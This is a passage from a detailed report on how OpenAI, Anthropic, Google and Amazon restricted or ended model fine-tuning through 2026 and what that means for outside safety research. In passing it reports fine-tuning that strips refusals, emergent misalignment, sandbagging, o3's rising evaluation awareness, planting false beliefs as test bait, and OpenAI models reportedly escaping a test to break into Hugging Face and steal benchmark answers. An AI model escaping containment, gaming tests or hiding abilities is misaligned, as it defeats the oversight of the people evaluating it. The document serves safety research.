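In 2025 OpenAI also began offering reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The purpose of fine-tuning had changed since 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* describes a service for specialised fields such as law, finance and security, where the customer supplies a way to score answers. OpenAI's own examples included medical diagnosis and finding relevant passages in case law. A better prompt is less likely to be enough for these tasks than for getting a model to answer in German.

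Customers could build their grader only from the parts that OpenAI's *Graders* lists:

- **Exact match.** The answer gets 1 if it matches the reference text and 0 otherwise.
- **Text similarity.** The score depends on how closely the wording resembles a reference answer.
- **Another model.** A second model reads the answer and gives it a number, following a prompt that the customer writes.
- **A Python program.** The customer's code calculates the score.

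A formula could combine several of these. In a worked example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of its score comes from choosing the right label (yes, no or needs review), and GPT-4o grades the explanation for the other half.

The scoring model had to be one of nine from OpenAI, the strongest of which was o3. A Python grader was limited to two minutes of running time and two gigabytes of memory, and it had no network access, so it couldn't query a customer's database or call a model.

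Ryan Greenblatt, who had led the work on password-locked models, tried the service about a month after it opened to the public. Greenblatt (2025), in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, found it useful for safety research but listed several more restrictions. Each training example could involve only one answer from the model, which ruled out tasks where the model acts, sees what happens and acts again. Customers couldn't use people or their own fine-tuned models as graders. An organisation had to verify its identity with photographs of someone's ID and face. By default it could run four jobs a day, at \$100 per hour of training plus the cost of any grading model. Even a job with 14 training examples and six validation examples took two hours, though Greenblatt thought the training itself should have taken about 20 minutes. Much of the remaining time went on setting up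 the job, checking the data and testing the finished model against OpenAI's usage policies.

Greenblatt's own test was to train o4-mini to write jokes, using graders that scored them for relevance and humour. The scores rose only slightly. The jokes weren't very funny, and they were crammed with references to the topic, which Greenblatt attributed to the relevance grader.

OpenAI moderated the process at both ends. An automated screen checked the training and test data before a job could run. After training, OpenAI tested the model in 13 categories:

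- hate, hate with threats, and threatening harassment
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- instructions for self-harm, and expressions of intent to self-harm
- violence, instructions for illicit acts, and propaganda
- advice that breaks OpenAI's policies
- sensitive and highly sensitive data

If too many answers in any one category failed, OpenAI blocked the model and told the customer which category had failed. It described the pass marks only as predefined.

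These 13 categories cover what a model's answers contain, not whether the model has become deceptive or generally malicious. A model with emergent misalignment would therefore fail only if enough of its answers fell into one of the categories. OpenAI's checks on supervised fine-tuning seem to have had a similar gap, because Costa and Vicente trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code through the service and then questioned the misaligned model.

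### GPT-5 stays in a private test

The largest restriction was on which models customers could fine-tune. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (October 2025) says reinforcement fine-tuning was generally available for o4-mini and in private testing for GPT-5. OpenAI was working with "dozens of customers" to refine the GPT-5 version before a wider release.

Those customers also got a more flexible service. According to a summary of a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2025), during training the model could use the customer's tools through public web addresses, and the customer's server could score each finished attempt. This removed two of the main limits that Greenblatt had described.

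The wider release never happened, and OpenAI's public guide still lists o4-mini as the only model for reinforcement fine-tuning. The newest models available for supervised fine-tuning are the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025. According to Sawers, OpenAI has confirmed that it will not add models or features while it winds down the platform. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why GPT-5 was left out. The reason could have been safety, cost, low demand or technical trouble. Knowing whether the private test succeeded would help narrow this down, but OpenAI hasn't published the results.

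### The closing timetable

The closure began on April 22, 2026, when OpenAI gave notice that it would retire a group of old models along with their fine-tuned versions. About two weeks later, it announced the end of fine-tuning. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists upcoming shutdowns, and from later updates to it.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never used fine-tuning can no longer start |
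| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that haven't run a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models shut down |
| January 6, 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

Reinforcement fine-tuning effectively ended on October 23, more than two months before the official closing date, because o4-mini was the only model it supported. The announcement in May didn't make this obvious.

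The last row is new since the summer. In May, OpenAI had reassured customers that their tuned models would keep running until it retired the base models. GPT-4.1 had no retirement date then, and one developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, expected six months' warning. OpenAI announced the January 14 shutdown on October 14, giving customers three months' notice. Under its policy, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a shorter period, and the announcement doesn't mention either reason. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the tuned model for eight days. As far as the public lists show, no model that customers could tune themselves will remain after the shutdown.

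OpenAI advised customers with tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano to switch to an untuned GPT-5.4 nano. It has since scheduled GPT-5.4 nano to shut down on April 1, 2027, less than six months after the tuned versions shut down, so customers who followed the advice may soon have to move again. They can reuse their prompts on the next model, but they will have no self-serve way to repeat their fine-tuning on it.

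OpenAI names no exception for researchers. Large customers have a partial one, since OpenAI's sales team can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. That might keep an old tuned model running, but OpenAI doesn't present it as a way to train new ones. The timetable applies only to the self-serve platform. It doesn't mention the programmes in which OpenAI's staff trained models for customers like Harvey, or the customers testing GPT-5, so a company with a large enough contract may still be able to negotiate an arrangement. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documents its own version of the service, with much the same graders. OpenAI's timetable doesn't cover that version.

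### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI's public pages give the dates of the closure but no reason for it. In an email to developers, which Sawers quotes, OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompt-based approaches were "now cheaper and faster". As a result, it said, it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

Sawers's account is second-hand and appeared on the blog of Tessl, a company that sells tools for managing what coding agents read. One recipient posted part of the email on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, but copied only the passages about dates. The longer forum thread offers some corroboration, as a developer there asks what people will do with the platform if models from GPT-5.5 onwards are good at following instructions. The quotation is probably accurate, though no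 complete copy of the email has turned up.

OpenAI's case for fine-tuning in 2023 was that customers needed it to get consistent formats and obedience to instructions. The email says they mostly no longer do. Experiments on prompting support this for tasks where somebody can write down the rule. The email doesn't address the specialised work in law and medicine for which OpenAI had introduced reinforcement fine-tuning a year earlier. It also claims only that fewer uses need training, so some still do.

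Prices support the claim about cost, at least for long prompts. By late 2025, VentureBeat listed GPT-5.1 at \$0.125 per million cached input tokens, while OpenAI charged \$3.75 per million for uncached input to a tuned GPT-4o. A customer could therefore send GPT-5.1 thirty cached tokens of fixed instructions for the price of one uncached token sent to the tuned GPT-4o. GPT-5.1's output was also cheaper, at \$10 per million tokens against \$15. But this compares a new model with an old one, and OpenAI could have set a different price for tuning. A developer in the forum thread complained of steep price rises for the models OpenAI released in 2026, so the price advantage may be smaller with GPT-5.5.

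Outsiders can't check the claim about falling demand, because OpenAI has published no usage figures since April 2024. Demand may well have fallen, but OpenAI's choices would have contributed to the drop. For a year before the announcement, customers had to choose between tuning a model from early 2025 and prompting a much newer one. Many would have picked the newer model even if they wanted to tune it.

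Nothing in the email suggests that safety drove the decision, and the timetable doesn't look like an emergency measure, since existing customers could still train models for eight months. OpenAI shut out new customers first, which fits an attempt to block attackers with new accounts equally as well as the routine closure of a product.

### Motives that outsiders infer

Developers and commentators have suggested other explanations for the closure. These explanations are compatible with OpenAI's stated reason, since a company can stop selling something both because fewer people need it and because it is troublesome to provide.

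**Upkeep** is the best-supported explanation. Rinat Abdullin of the consultancy BitGN, quoted by Sawers, considers fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. OpenAI had to screen every dataset and test every finished model. For reinforcement fine-tuning, it billed customers only for the core training time, so it paid for those checks itself. In June 2026 it also announced the end of three other developer products: its evaluation platform, a visual tool for building agents, and stored prompts. When it retired the old models that April, it said it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model easier. These changes are consistent with OpenAI simplifying what it sells, but it hasn't given upkeep as its reason for ending fine-tuning.

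**Scarce computing capacity** is a plausible motive for the closure, but there is little direct evidence for it. One developer in the forum thread guessed that fine-tuning might return once OpenAI's Stargate data centres provide "gpu power to spare", and another poster wondered whether the closure was meant to save money. Neither offered any evidence. The guess is sensible because OpenAI has to keep an old model loaded on its chips for customers who use tuned versions of it. This would take more capacity if OpenAI trains all the weights instead of adapters. However, the early steps of the closure would have freed very little capacity, because they shut out only organisations that had never tuned a model or had stopped using theirs. The shutdown on January 14 will free much more, but it also applies to the ordinary versions of those models.

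**Competition with customers** is harder to assess. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that leading AI companies may start to keep their best models for their own products, because a customer with the same model can build a rival product. The article doesn't mention fine-tuning, and it reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea and said he wanted everyone to have the technology. Still, some circumstances fit this explanation. The tuned model that OpenAI showed off in 2024 powered a coding assistant, and OpenAI now sells its own, Codex. Its plan to cut off Cursor shows that it will consider refusing to supply a competitor. But ending fine-tuning would be a poor way to hold competitors back, because they can still prompt OpenAI's newest models and the most serious ones already train open-weight models. The closure also affects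 thousands of customers who don't compete with OpenAI.

**Fear of copying** has the weakest support, mainly because a competitor doesn't need a fine-tuning service to copy some of a closed model's abilities. Anyone who can prompt the model can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. OpenAI also released distillation tools for its own customers in October 2024, according to *Voice-to-Voice and More for GPT-4o API*, so it didn't then see a need to keep the technique from them.

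## Anthropic and Google: two other policies

Customers can no longer tune any Claude model by themselves. Anthropic allowed it for one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024 until March 2026, and hasn't allowed it for any newer model. Google dropped tuning from its developer API in 2025 but kept it in its enterprise cloud, where customers can now tune Gemini 3.8 Flash and three other light models. Google hasn't announced tuning for any Gemini 4 model. Neither company appears to have said publicly why customers can't tune its strongest models.

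### Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's cloud

Anthropic offered fine-tuning through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out models from many developers. In early 2024, a team of AWS experts began helping selected customers tune Claude on their own data. A self-serve preview opened in July, and fine-tuning became generally available on November 1. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Bedrock was then the only managed service that could tune a Claude model.

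Haiku was the smallest and cheapest of the Claude 3 models, and Anthropic pitched a tuned Haiku as a replacement for the larger Sonnet and Opus on specialised tasks. The main evidence in Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) is an experiment on moderating internet forum comments, in which the model had to identify insults, threats and explicit content. Tuning raised accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut the tokens per query by 85%.

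This is a very large gain on high-volume sorting, a task that suits a small tuned model. A forum's idea of an insult is also easier to show in examples than to write down. But Anthropic didn't publish the prompt it gave the untuned model, so readers can't tell how much of the gap a better prompt would have closed. It also didn't report how Sonnet or Opus did on the same comments, which a customer would need to know before replacing either with the tuned model.

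The customer stories are weaker evidence. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, reported a 73% increase in positive feedback on its support agents' responses and a 37% improvement in its performance indicators for telecoms tasks, but neither figure comes with a baseline. Thomson Reuters said only that it expected improvements.

Anthropic said that its tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's "low risk of harmful outputs". That may have been true for ordinary customers' data, but the attack on Claude 3 Haiku described earlier showed that it wasn't true for an attacker's. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded that Haiku tuning had safety measures in place, but its source was AWS's own announcement.

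Anthropic also assured customers that a customer's training data would stay inside their AWS environment, and that Bedrock would train a private copy of the model that only that customer could use.

### How the offer ended

Claude tuning ended because AWS retired Claude 3 Haiku. Neither Anthropic nor AWS announced the end of tuning itself. AWS marks ageing models as "legacy" at least six months before removing them, and under its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* rules, customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on a legacy model. Claude 3 Haiku became a legacy model on March 10, 2026, in Oregon, the only region where customers could tune it, and AWS removed it there on September 10.

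Between those dates, customers could still run models they had already tuned, including ones they had not deployed before. From June, they had to expect higher prices, set by Anthropic. The untuned model remained available in a few other regions until November, but customers could not train it there.

The dates are easy to get wrong because AWS's list of tunable models still included Claude 3 Haiku in July, four months after the last possible tuning job. Anthropic's own API follows a separate schedule. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists April 20 as the date Claude 3 Haiku shut down there and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the recommended replacement. Customers with a tuned model had to go back to prompting if they switched to Haiku 4.5, since neither it nor its successor, Haiku 5.5, appears to have been opened to public tuning.

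Large customers may still be able to negotiate exceptions. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that the Claude API doesn't offer fine-tuning, but that they can ask their Anthropic contact about it. It publishes no terms, prices or eligible models for this. AWS also allows a customer to arrange privately with a model's developer to keep using the model after its removal date.

### Anthropic's reasons

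Anthropic doesn't appear to have said why it keeps newer models closed to tuning. It says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, which explains why Claude 3 Haiku was retired but not why it has no tunable successor.

The nearest thing to an argument is Anthropic's advice to developers on how to choose between the two methods. In its guide to prompting, Anthropic lists these advantages over fine-tuning, among others:

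- A new prompt shows its effect almost at once, so a developer can try many versions quickly.
- Prompting needs few or no labelled examples.
- Models make much better use of outside material, such as retrieved documents, when it is in the prompt.
- Fine-tuning can make a model forget general knowledge, and prompting can't.

The evidence in earlier sections mostly supports these reasons for trying prompting first, but they don't explain why a customer who has already tried it, and has thousands of good examples, should be unable to fine-tune the model. In 2024 Anthropic was telling such customers that fine-tuning would improve accuracy and make formatting more consistent.

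Prompting has also replaced smaller controls. Developers could once use settings such as temperature to adjust how randomly a model picks its next token. Anthropic removed these settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and advises developers to steer the model with prompts instead. Since July, Google's new Flash models have ignored these settings, and they also reject any request that ends with a turn written for the model. Developers had used such turns to write the opening words of an answer. This helped them control its format, but it was also an obvious way to get around refusals that depend on the first few tokens.

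### Google's long wait for Gemini 3

Google sells Gemini to developers through the Gemini API, a simpler service for individuals and small teams, and through an enterprise cloud platform for companies. Google renamed the enterprise platform from Vertex AI to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026.

Tuning disappeared from the Gemini API the same way it later did for Claude. Google deprecated Gemini 1.5 Flash, the last model that supported it, in May 2025. In *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated in November 2025, Google directs people to Vertex AI and promises to bring tuning back, but gives no date. It asks developers to write in if fine-tuning matters to them.

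In late 2025, Google restricted fine-tuning less than OpenAI or Anthropic did, according to a Future of Life Institute comparison of the three companies. Google let Vertex AI customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the institute used to represent Google's frontier. OpenAI didn't offer tuning of GPT-5 to the public, and Anthropic offered tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, which was more than a year and a half old.

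Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 without support for fine-tuning. In spring 2026, a customer who ran tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product asked on Google's forum how to plan for the move to Gemini 3 (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to shut down on June 17, 2026, and no Gemini 3 model could be tuned.

Google released the first option four weeks before that deadline, as a limited preview on the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the dates for each model. Google calls a product "generally available" when it considers it ready for live use.

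| Model | Model generally available | Tuning preview | Tuning generally available | Days from model to tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 7 | May 20 | October 19 | 165 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | June 22 | October 19 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 21 | None announced | October 19 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | None announced | November 20 | 79 |

The wait for tuning has been getting shorter, but some models never got it. Google skipped Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and it hasn't announced tuning for any Pro model since 2.5. The forum customer who had asked about 3.1 Pro would have had to move to a lighter model.

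Tuning is also further behind than the 79 days suggest. On November 12, Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast model for everyday work, with instructions for moving to it from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tuning for 3.8 Flash did not become generally available until eight days later.

Prompts can be moved to a new model much faster than fine-tuning can. CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing security holes in code, gets its specialised behaviour from prompts, skills and the software around the model. It supported the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on the day of its general release, and each of the next three within a week. A company that had put the same expertise into a tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash would have no newer Gemini model to tune.

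Google hasn't publicly explained the delay or why it skipped some models. Its release notes list only what has become available.

### What a Google customer gets

Google's supervised tuning trains an adapter. The customer uploads examples and can set the size of the adapter, the number of passes through the data and the size of the training steps. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends using at least 100 to 500 examples and leaving the settings at their defaults on the first try.

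Fine-tuning has a drawback for newer models, which normally reason in writing before they answer. The training examples contain only answers, so the model learns to answer directly. For this reason, Google Cloud advised customers in late 2025 to turn reasoning off in tuned models or set it to its lowest level. This is fine for simple tasks such as sorting emails, but on work that needs several steps of thought, customers lose much of what they were paying for.

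Reinforcement fine-tuning avoids this problem because the model generates its own attempts and can reason in them. Google has offered it as a preview since June 2026, first for Gemini 3.5 Flash and then also for 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service much like the one OpenAI was closing. The customer scores answers with a program, another model or a custom method, and can train with reasoning set to minimal or high. The customer can also start with supervised tuning and then switch to reinforcement, which helps when the original model almost never succeeds.

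Running a tuned Gemini 3 model costs 1.5 times as much as running the original, the same ratio that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, so the break-even cut on input is again a third. But the surcharge also applies to output. Let $r$ be the price ratio, $s$ the share of the prompt that tuning removes, and $\rho$ the cost of the output divided by the cost of the input before tuning. If the answers stay the same length, the total bill falls only when

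$$s > \Big(1 - \frac{1}{r}\Big)(1 + \rho)$$

If an output token costs six times as much as an input token, then $\rho$ is 0.75 for a call with 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and the customer has to cut the prompt by 58%. If the call's total output cost is at least twice its total input cost, no cut is large enough.

So shorter prompts alone often won't justify tuning Gemini, but shorter output might. Reasoning counts as output, so a tuned model that answers directly produces much less output.

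### Variants for approved customers

Some customers want fine-tuning because a model refuses legitimate work. Security firms, for example, need a model to write attack code to test defences. Google and Anthropic have started to meet this need without letting customers do the training.

Google offers special versions of several models for defensive security work, including Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon, but only to organisations it has approved. Google itself gave an earlier one, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, further training for security tasks. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets verified organisations use certain Claude models with some default restrictions lifted. Anthropic may do this by changing the filters around the model without changing its weights.

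For a vendor worried about misuse, this has an advantage over a fine-tuning service because the vendor chooses the training data and knows what it has changed, so it only has to vet the customer. It doesn't help customers whose needs the vendor hasn't anticipated. A security firm can apply for a more permissive model, but a forum that wants its own definition of an insult has to rely on prompts.

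### What Google's case tests

OpenAI told customers in May 2026 that better models and cheaper prompting had reduced the need for fine-tuning. Google's models had also improved, and it too sold cheap cached prompts, but it kept expanding its fine-tuning service. Google opened its first Gemini 3 tuning preview on May 20, 13 days after OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers. Since then, Google has added reinforcement tuning, a visual interface for running it, reserved capacity for tuned models and support for customers' own encryption keys.

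Companies don't usually build all this for a product nobody wants, so what Google has built is decent evidence that some customers still want tuning as models improve, and that screening and upkeep don't make it impractical for a large vendor. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, which said only that fewer uses need tuning. Without usage figures from either company, outsiders can't tell whether Google is serving a large market or a small and loyal one.

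Google may also have a different reason to keep offering fine-tuning. It runs a cloud business, as does Amazon, and cloud customers expect a full set of tools. Even modest demand for tuning could be worth meeting if doing so keeps a large customer from leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic have less of this incentive. The incentive would also explain why Google kept tuning in its enterprise cloud after dropping it from the developer API, although Google hasn't said so.

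The restriction to lighter models has at least two possible explanations. One is that customers want to tune small models, because replacing a large model with a small tuned one saves the most money. The other is caution about models that are well ahead of anything an attacker can download. Google allowed tuning of 2.5 Pro, which doesn't fit a long-standing policy of caution very well. A light model from late 2026 may also be more capable than 2.5 Pro was.

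It's too early to conclude much from the absence of Gemini 4, because the oldest of the four models had been generally available for less than eight weeks at the start of December 2026. If Hydrogen takes as long as 3.8 Flash did, customers will be able to tune it around the end of January 2027. If they still can't tune it by the summer, a deliberate policy will look more likely than a backlog.

### Who can tune what in December 2026

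Amazon's own models follow a pattern similar to Google's. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) introduced Nova 2 Lite, for everyday tasks, and a preview of the larger Nova 2 Pro. Customers could fine-tune Lite. The following July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed the previous generation's Pro among the models customers could fine-tune, but not Nova 2 Pro.

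That list had 15 models in July. Nine are now closed to new training, including Claude 3 Haiku and an Amazon image generator. The other seven are Meta's Llama models, which AWS has either removed or moved to legacy status. The six still open are all Amazon's. For reinforcement fine-tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* also lists two open-weight models from other companies.

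| Service | Supervised fine-tuning (newest text models) | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | None | Recent users only, until January 6, 2027 |
| Anthropic | None | None | Customers can ask about custom work |
| Google, Gemini API | None since May 2025 | None | Google planned to restore tuning, with no date |
| Google, enterprise cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite | Reinforcement tuning is a preview |
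| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite; Nova Pro, Lite and Micro | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | No new jobs once a model becomes legacy |

Microsoft also sells tuning of OpenAI's models, under its own terms.

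## What outside researchers can still do

Researchers outside OpenAI discovered emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o through OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, and the clearest evidence for subliminal learning also came from models trained that way. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, nobody will be able to repeat those experiments through OpenAI. Outside researchers can still fine-tune a few closed models, namely Google's lighter Gemini models and Amazon's Nova. Otherwise, they have to use an open-weight model, get an invitation from the developer, or rely on the developer's own published studies.

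Researchers can use open-weight models to learn how training works in general, but not to find out what a particular closed model is capable of. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun giving outside evaluators access, and those evaluators see a great deal, but the terms published so far don't guarantee that evaluators can train anything.

### What prompting alone can't study

To study how a trait spreads through training, researchers have to choose the data, train one model on it and another on a control, and compare the two. The number lists that passed on a love of cats when a model was trained on them had no effect in a prompt, so a researcher limited to prompts would have concluded that such lists were harmless. Prompts can produce something like emergent misalignment in some models, but researchers have to train a model to test whether mixing ordinary data into the training data hides it or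 whether inoculation prompting prevents it.

Outside researchers face the same problem when they try to explain misbehaviour after the fact. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a hacking benchmark. METR then said that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, METR also wanted ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers who can only prompt the model may be able to reproduce the behaviour, but they can't trace its cause this way.

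Since GPT-4, evaluators have wanted to fine-tune models to find upper bounds on their abilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, said it would need to do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the dangerous abilities of the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched. With prompting alone, an evaluator can report only a lower bound. A developer can help by providing a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. This deals with refusals, but a model that deliberately underperforms (sandbags) might still do so.

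In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable to evaluators when users can train the model too. That reason no longer applies if the vendor stops selling fine-tuning, but evaluators still have reason to want access because the model may be hiding an ability, and someone may steal the weights and train them.

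Restrictions on fine-tuning most affect tests of how well safety training lasts. Researchers run these tests by training the model further and checking whether it still refuses, which they can't do through prompting. Jailbreaks instead test whether refusals hold up against clever prompts.

Durability matters even for a model that no customer can tune, because the developer continues to train it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 went from mentioning that it might be under evaluation 2% of the time to over 20% during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. Some bad behaviour also increases during training and then stops being visible, so a test of the finished model can miss it. Prompting helps researchers detect such changes if the developer shares checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved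 at different points in training.

Evaluators can also use fine-tuning to set up tests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest training checkpoints on invented documents to measure how strongly the checkpoints seek reward, and planting false beliefs as bait. A prompt could state the same falsehood, but Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models often drop a false claim under pressure, so prompting would make the bait weaker.

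### Open-weight models and hosted training

An open-weight model gives a researcher more control than OpenAI's fine-tuning service did. Nief and colleagues varied the size of the adapter, then trained all the weights instead, and found that subliminal learning in Qwen depends on that choice. Researchers don't need their own computing cluster, because hosted services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker can train even the large Qwen models that Costa and Vicente used.

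The best open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones. In Cursor's programming results, Composer 2.5, whose predecessor started as the open-weight Kimi K2.5, trailed Fable 5 by almost ten points. This is a rough measure of the gap, and probably an underestimate for a researcher who downloads a model, since Cursor had done a great deal of its own training on Composer.

Whether the gap matters depends on whether findings carry over. Several research teams have run similar experiments on both kinds of model:

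| Finding | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code causes broad misalignment | Yes: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes: two large Qwen models |
| Fine-tuning removes refusals | Yes: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku | Yes: Llama 2, gpt-oss-20B |
| Training implants a false belief | Yes: GPT-4.1 | Yes: Llama and Qwen models |
| Number lists pass on a preference | Reliably: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | A few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, never in Llama 3.1 |
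| Harmful advice in a prompt causes broad misalignment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 | No consistent effect in smaller models |

The first three findings carried over, but the size of the effect differed. Insecure code, for example, lowered GPT-4.1's alignment score much more than Qwen3-235B's. Subliminal learning is a warning against relying on open-weight models alone, because Cloud and colleagues might have dismissed it as a quirk if they had studied only those models.

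None of the closed models in the first four rows is newer than GPT-4.1. Outsiders have had no public way to train GPT-5.5 or a current Claude on insecure code, so the evidence that these effects persist in the strongest models is indirect.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the obvious model to study next, if Google's terms allow the experiment. Google lets customers set the size of the adapter, so a researcher could test whether subliminal learning in a recent closed model depends on that size. OpenAI's service never made this test possible.

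None of this helps researchers set an upper bound on what a model could do with fine-tuning. A result about how training works may hold for many models, but researchers can't learn how good Fable would become at hacking exercises by training Kimi on them.

### Access by invitation

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The companies have since carried this out quite differently.

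Anthropic announced its arrangement on October 15. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk evaluation teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

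Infobae lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models has to meet:

- enough expertise to notice when a test fails, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned
- financial and operational independence from the company
- access that extends to how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work
- freedom to publish without prior restrictions

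Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less access than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also has an intermediate level of access, where evaluators see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval.

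Neither account mentions fine-tuning. METR may well have access to it in practice, since the general promise of parity with Anthropic's risk teams would include training a model if those teams can do so, but this is an inference.

On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes much of the description of their work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

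Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Those staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce.

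OpenAI has more control over what Transluce and Apollo publish than Anthropic has over what METR publishes. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

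The quoted terms don't mention fine-tuning either. METR may run "elicitation experiments" and sample from checkpoints, and Apollo gets the tools and computing it needs for independent testing. The terms on elicitation experiments and independent testing could be read to include training, but sampling from a checkpoint runs the model without changing it. METR had asked for more in October, when it said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

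Critics have focused on other limits. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

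For research on training, who gets access matters as much as what they can see. Both companies choose their evaluators and agree on a scope with them in advance, which suits an audit, where the questions are known, but not discovery. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident when they asked a model trained on insecure code about itself, a question no company would have listed in an agreement. They could follow up the finding without asking anyone because they had a self-serve account.

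### Checking a laboratory's own studies

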